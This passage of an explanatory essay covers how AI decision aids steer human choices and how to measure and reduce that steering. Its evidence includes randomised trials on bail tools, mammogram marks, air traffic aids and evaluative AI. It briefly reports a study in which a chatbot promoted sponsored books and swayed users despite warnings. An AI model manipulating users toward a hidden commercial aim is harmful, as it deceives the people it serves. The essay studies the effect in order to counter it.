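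The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty applies even if software proposed the target, and whether or not anyone classes that software as a weapon. An officer who has an hour to check a name and spends 20 seconds on it could breach the duty. What counts as feasible is less clear when the software produces hundreds of names a day and commanders expect an answer on all of them.

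## Ways to measure and reduce the influence, and what they cost

An intelligence officer who approves nearly every name on a list may be following the list, or may have reached the same conclusions independently. The approval records look the same either way. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the facts fixed, randomly varying how people see them, and comparing what people choose. Steering is then the difference between two shares:

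S = P(A | display 1) − P(A | display 2)

Here A is one of the options, and both displays are accurate accounts of the same facts.

Suppose 600 bridge managers must decide whether to repair the two corroded cables in the earlier example. A researcher randomly gives 200 of them the reassuring summary, 200 the worrying summary and 200 the inspector's full report. If 60 managers (30%) order repairs after the reassuring summary and 110 (55%) after the worrying one, the difference in repair rates, S, is 25 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is S ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), or about 16 to 34 points, where p₁ and p₂ are the two repair rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

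If 90 managers (45%) order repairs after reading the full report, the reassuring summary lowered the share by 15 percentage points and the worrying one raised it by 10. Without this third group, nobody could tell which summary had the larger effect. The full report's order and tone can also influence managers, but this group shows what they would have done without the summarising software.

Small effects take many decisions to measure. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 1,600 people in each group, and halving the difference quadruples that number. A shopping site can easily reach these numbers, but a hospital with a dozen specialists cannot. S also measures only the net effect, so it is zero if a display pushes as many people towards a repair as away from it.

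### Why agreement does not measure influence

Researchers often report how frequently people agree with the AI, as in eight of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI. But people and AI often reach the same answer independently, so a high rate of agreement may reflect very little influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomly varied whether the judge saw a tool's risk scores and its recommendation, which was either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't, so the tool raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

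The published counts also show how a total can hide steering.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the tool | Cash bail when the judge saw the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

The tool widened the gap between decisions for the two groups of defendants, an effect that comparing only the totals would miss. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed preliminary data from the trial, also found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The judge's error rate was the same with and without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a wider review that decision aids have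 so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Another common method is to ask people for a decision, show them the machine's output, and count how many change their minds. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this design. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that it can't measure the machine's influence when the person and the machine agreed from the start. Asking for a decision first can also change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may use the machine differently. And the method can't measure the effect of a filter, since a recruiter has no first opinion of an application that the software has removed.

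Conversations with language models are even harder to score. A chatbot may argue for both options or decline to recommend either, and an early suggestion may shape a much later decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore proposes tracking reliance over the whole conversation. Random assignment is a simpler way to measure the end result. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books in their experiment at random, so they could compare people's choices with the 20% expected by chance, regardless of what the chatbot said.

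### Judging first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Such remedies have had mixed results. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, seven found that an intervention helped people rely on AI appropriately, five found that one made things worse, and six found no effect. Some studies are counted more than once.

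Making people decide before they see the machine's output is one way to get them to weigh the evidence. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, using students who had learned to spot cancers in mammograms. In each condition, a student examined 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. In those 100 images, the software marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in 20. It also put false marks on a quarter of the healthy images.

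Students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start. When they answered before seeing the marks and could then change their answer, they missed 21%, without significantly more false alarms. They improved most clearly on images with a mark in the wrong place. They did not improve significantly on cancers without a mark, so answering first did not clearly protect them from being reassured by an unmarked image.

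Judging first also made correct marks less useful. Students missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. This cost grows as software improves. Kunar's averages imply that judging first would stop reducing misses once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers. (The range depends on whether the overall figures give equal weight to every cancer or to each of the three kinds of marking.)

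Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could ask for the marks after answering, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, although their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%. People who have to ask for help may mostly work without it.

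People may also search less carefully when they know software will help them. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tracked the eyes of 48 people without medical training as they searched artificial breast images. Before the software marked possible targets, people looked at less of the image than they did when they expected no marks. But they still found unmarked targets about as often as they did without the software.

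Experts may rely too little on AI advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which radiologists who made their own judgment first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

### Warnings and labels

Telling users that a system makes mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told some students about the benefits of marks on mammograms and others about the dangers. A mild warning that the marks could make them miss a cancer made no difference.

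Some students got a much stronger warning, which said that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. When half the images contained a cancer, these students missed fewer cancers if the mark was in the wrong place, and false marks misled them less often. They did just as well as the other group when the marks were correct. When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, which is closer to real screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

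The comparison also favours the warning, because the researchers had told the other group to use the marks, and that encouragement may explain some of the difference. The strong warning is not very practical either, because an organisation has little reason to buy a system it wants its staff to ignore.

Warnings and labels did little against a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues told one group in the book experiment that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who saw no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published standard errors suggest that the true reduction was at most about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, when only a fifth of the books were sponsored.

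Many people who were shown the labels don't seem to have taken them in. The group's average accuracy at identifying the promoted books was only 35.1%. When the researchers later told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as among people who had seen no labels.

By contrast, the warning banner in the British election experiment considerably weakened the effect of biased rankings, probably because people who distrust a ranking can scroll down to other pages. A chatbot's users may still depend on it to describe the alternatives, even if they distrust it. Warnings therefore seem most useful when people can easily act on them.

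### Showing the raw data

Users can check an analysis if they can see the data behind it. Air traffic controllers' displays normally show aircraft from above, which makes differences in height hard to judge. Wickens reports that in the experiments on faulty advice to controllers, half of the 48 participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side.

*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the side view offset the loss in performance by 30% when the aid first failed. It also lowered participants' workload and improved their awareness of the situation. Wickens calls this kind of remedy a possible "free lunch" because it reduces the effect of the failure without giving up the benefits of automation.

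The aid in these experiments recommended manoeuvres, so the experiments do not directly test the effect of a misleading description. The same remedy should still help against filters and scores, because it restores information that the system has left out or condensed. It would probably help less against the wording of a summary once people have read it.

The side view took little effort to use because a controller can see the traffic at a glance. A recruiter with 4,000 applications already has the raw data, but checking it means doing the reading that the recruiter bought the software to avoid.

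### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a compromise between showing people raw data and giving them a finished conclusion in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In this approach, called evaluative AI, a person picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. This addresses one-sided selection, such as a summary that mentions only the symptoms that fit one disease. The system may still influence the decision, though, by filtering out options it rates as unlikely.

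Le and colleagues built a version that calculates the weight of each piece of evidence:

weight = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is a possible answer, such as "this house is expensive", and *x* is a fact about the house. If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do, the ratio is 3, so a fireplace counts in favour of "expensive". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, so the fact counts against the answer.

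In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Some people saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
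| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Evaluative AI made people much less likely to share the model's mistakes without taking them longer, but also somewhat less likely to benefit when the model was right. By these figures, it leads to more correct answers only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. That threshold is an upper estimate, because someone who rejects the model's wrong price can still choose another wrong one. The experiment also had no unaided group, so some of the people who agreed with the model's mistakes might have made them anyway.

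Evidence can mislead people even when it comes without a recommendation. In a smaller experiment where people explained their answers, all the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The average squared error was 0.200 for people without help, 0.173 for those given only a recommendation, and 0.230 for those given buttons that revealed evidence for and against. The groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no good evidence that any kind of help made the estimates better or worse.

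The evidence slowed people down, from 41 seconds per stranger to 52. Only 63% of those with the buttons opened the evidence for every stranger, which again shows the weakness of optional help. When people explained their estimates afterwards, those who had worked alone mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. The system may have narrowed what people thought about even though it recommended nothing. But some of them may have mentioned the AI instead of characteristics.

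A similar approach for language models is to list the sources behind an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. But in the AI search experiment described earlier, citations made people trust answers more even when the citations were wrong. Presumably, listing sources protects people who open them but makes others more confident in the answer without checking it.

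### Independent second opinions

In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and any disagreement goes to arbitration. Kunar cites evidence that a second reader reduces missed cancers. The second reader can correct for cues and omissions unless both readers relied on the same ones.

In one study that Kunar describes, researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into routine work, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. If two readers' errors were independent, both would miss such a cancer only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both had been reassured by seeing that the same software had marked nothing, the figure could be much closer to 30%. Asking two chatbots that draw on the same web pages has the same weakness. A second opinion is most useful when the second person or system works from the original material and hasn't seen the first one's output.

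The obvious drawback of double reading is that it needs about twice as many readers, and Kunar doubts that it will remain sustainable as the number of women who need screening grows. Using software as the second reader is cheaper, but it only helps if people take notice of it.

### Auditing what the system leaves out

An organisation can audit a filter by having people review a random sample of what it rejected. The reviewers should see these items mixed with accepted ones, without knowing which are which, so that the filter's decisions don't influence them.

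Suppose a filter rejects 4,000 job applications and recruiters review a random sample of 100. If five of those applicants deserve an interview, the filter has probably rejected about 200 who do, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 450. At five minutes per application, reviewing the sample takes about eight hours, while reviewing all 4,000 would take more than 330. If none of the 100 deserves an interview, the filter could still have rejected about 120 people who do.

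This audit estimates how many good applicants the filter removed, but not how many hiring decisions it changed. To measure that, the employer could return a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to the shortlist and see how often managers hire them. This would also address what Ben-Michael and colleagues call the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Managers would have to interview some weaker candidates.

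One way to audit a summary is to compare it with its source. To check for uneven coverage, Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each part. They also tested 18 ways to correct problems in a model's output and found that some targeted ones can work. One summarises the beginning, middle and end separately and gives them almost equal space. Another makes the model less likely to choose negative words.

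These corrections also involve judgements. Giving every part of a document equal space makes sense only if every part matters equally. In the bridge report, the clause about the hidden anchors may matter more than everything else. Discouraging negative words could soften criticism that a product deserves.

*REFER* (2025) tries a different correction for summaries of opinions, prompting the model to reason about how common each view is. This made the summaries fairer, especially when the model also reasoned step by step. It would not correct for fake product reviews, though, because each fake makes the view it expresses look more common.
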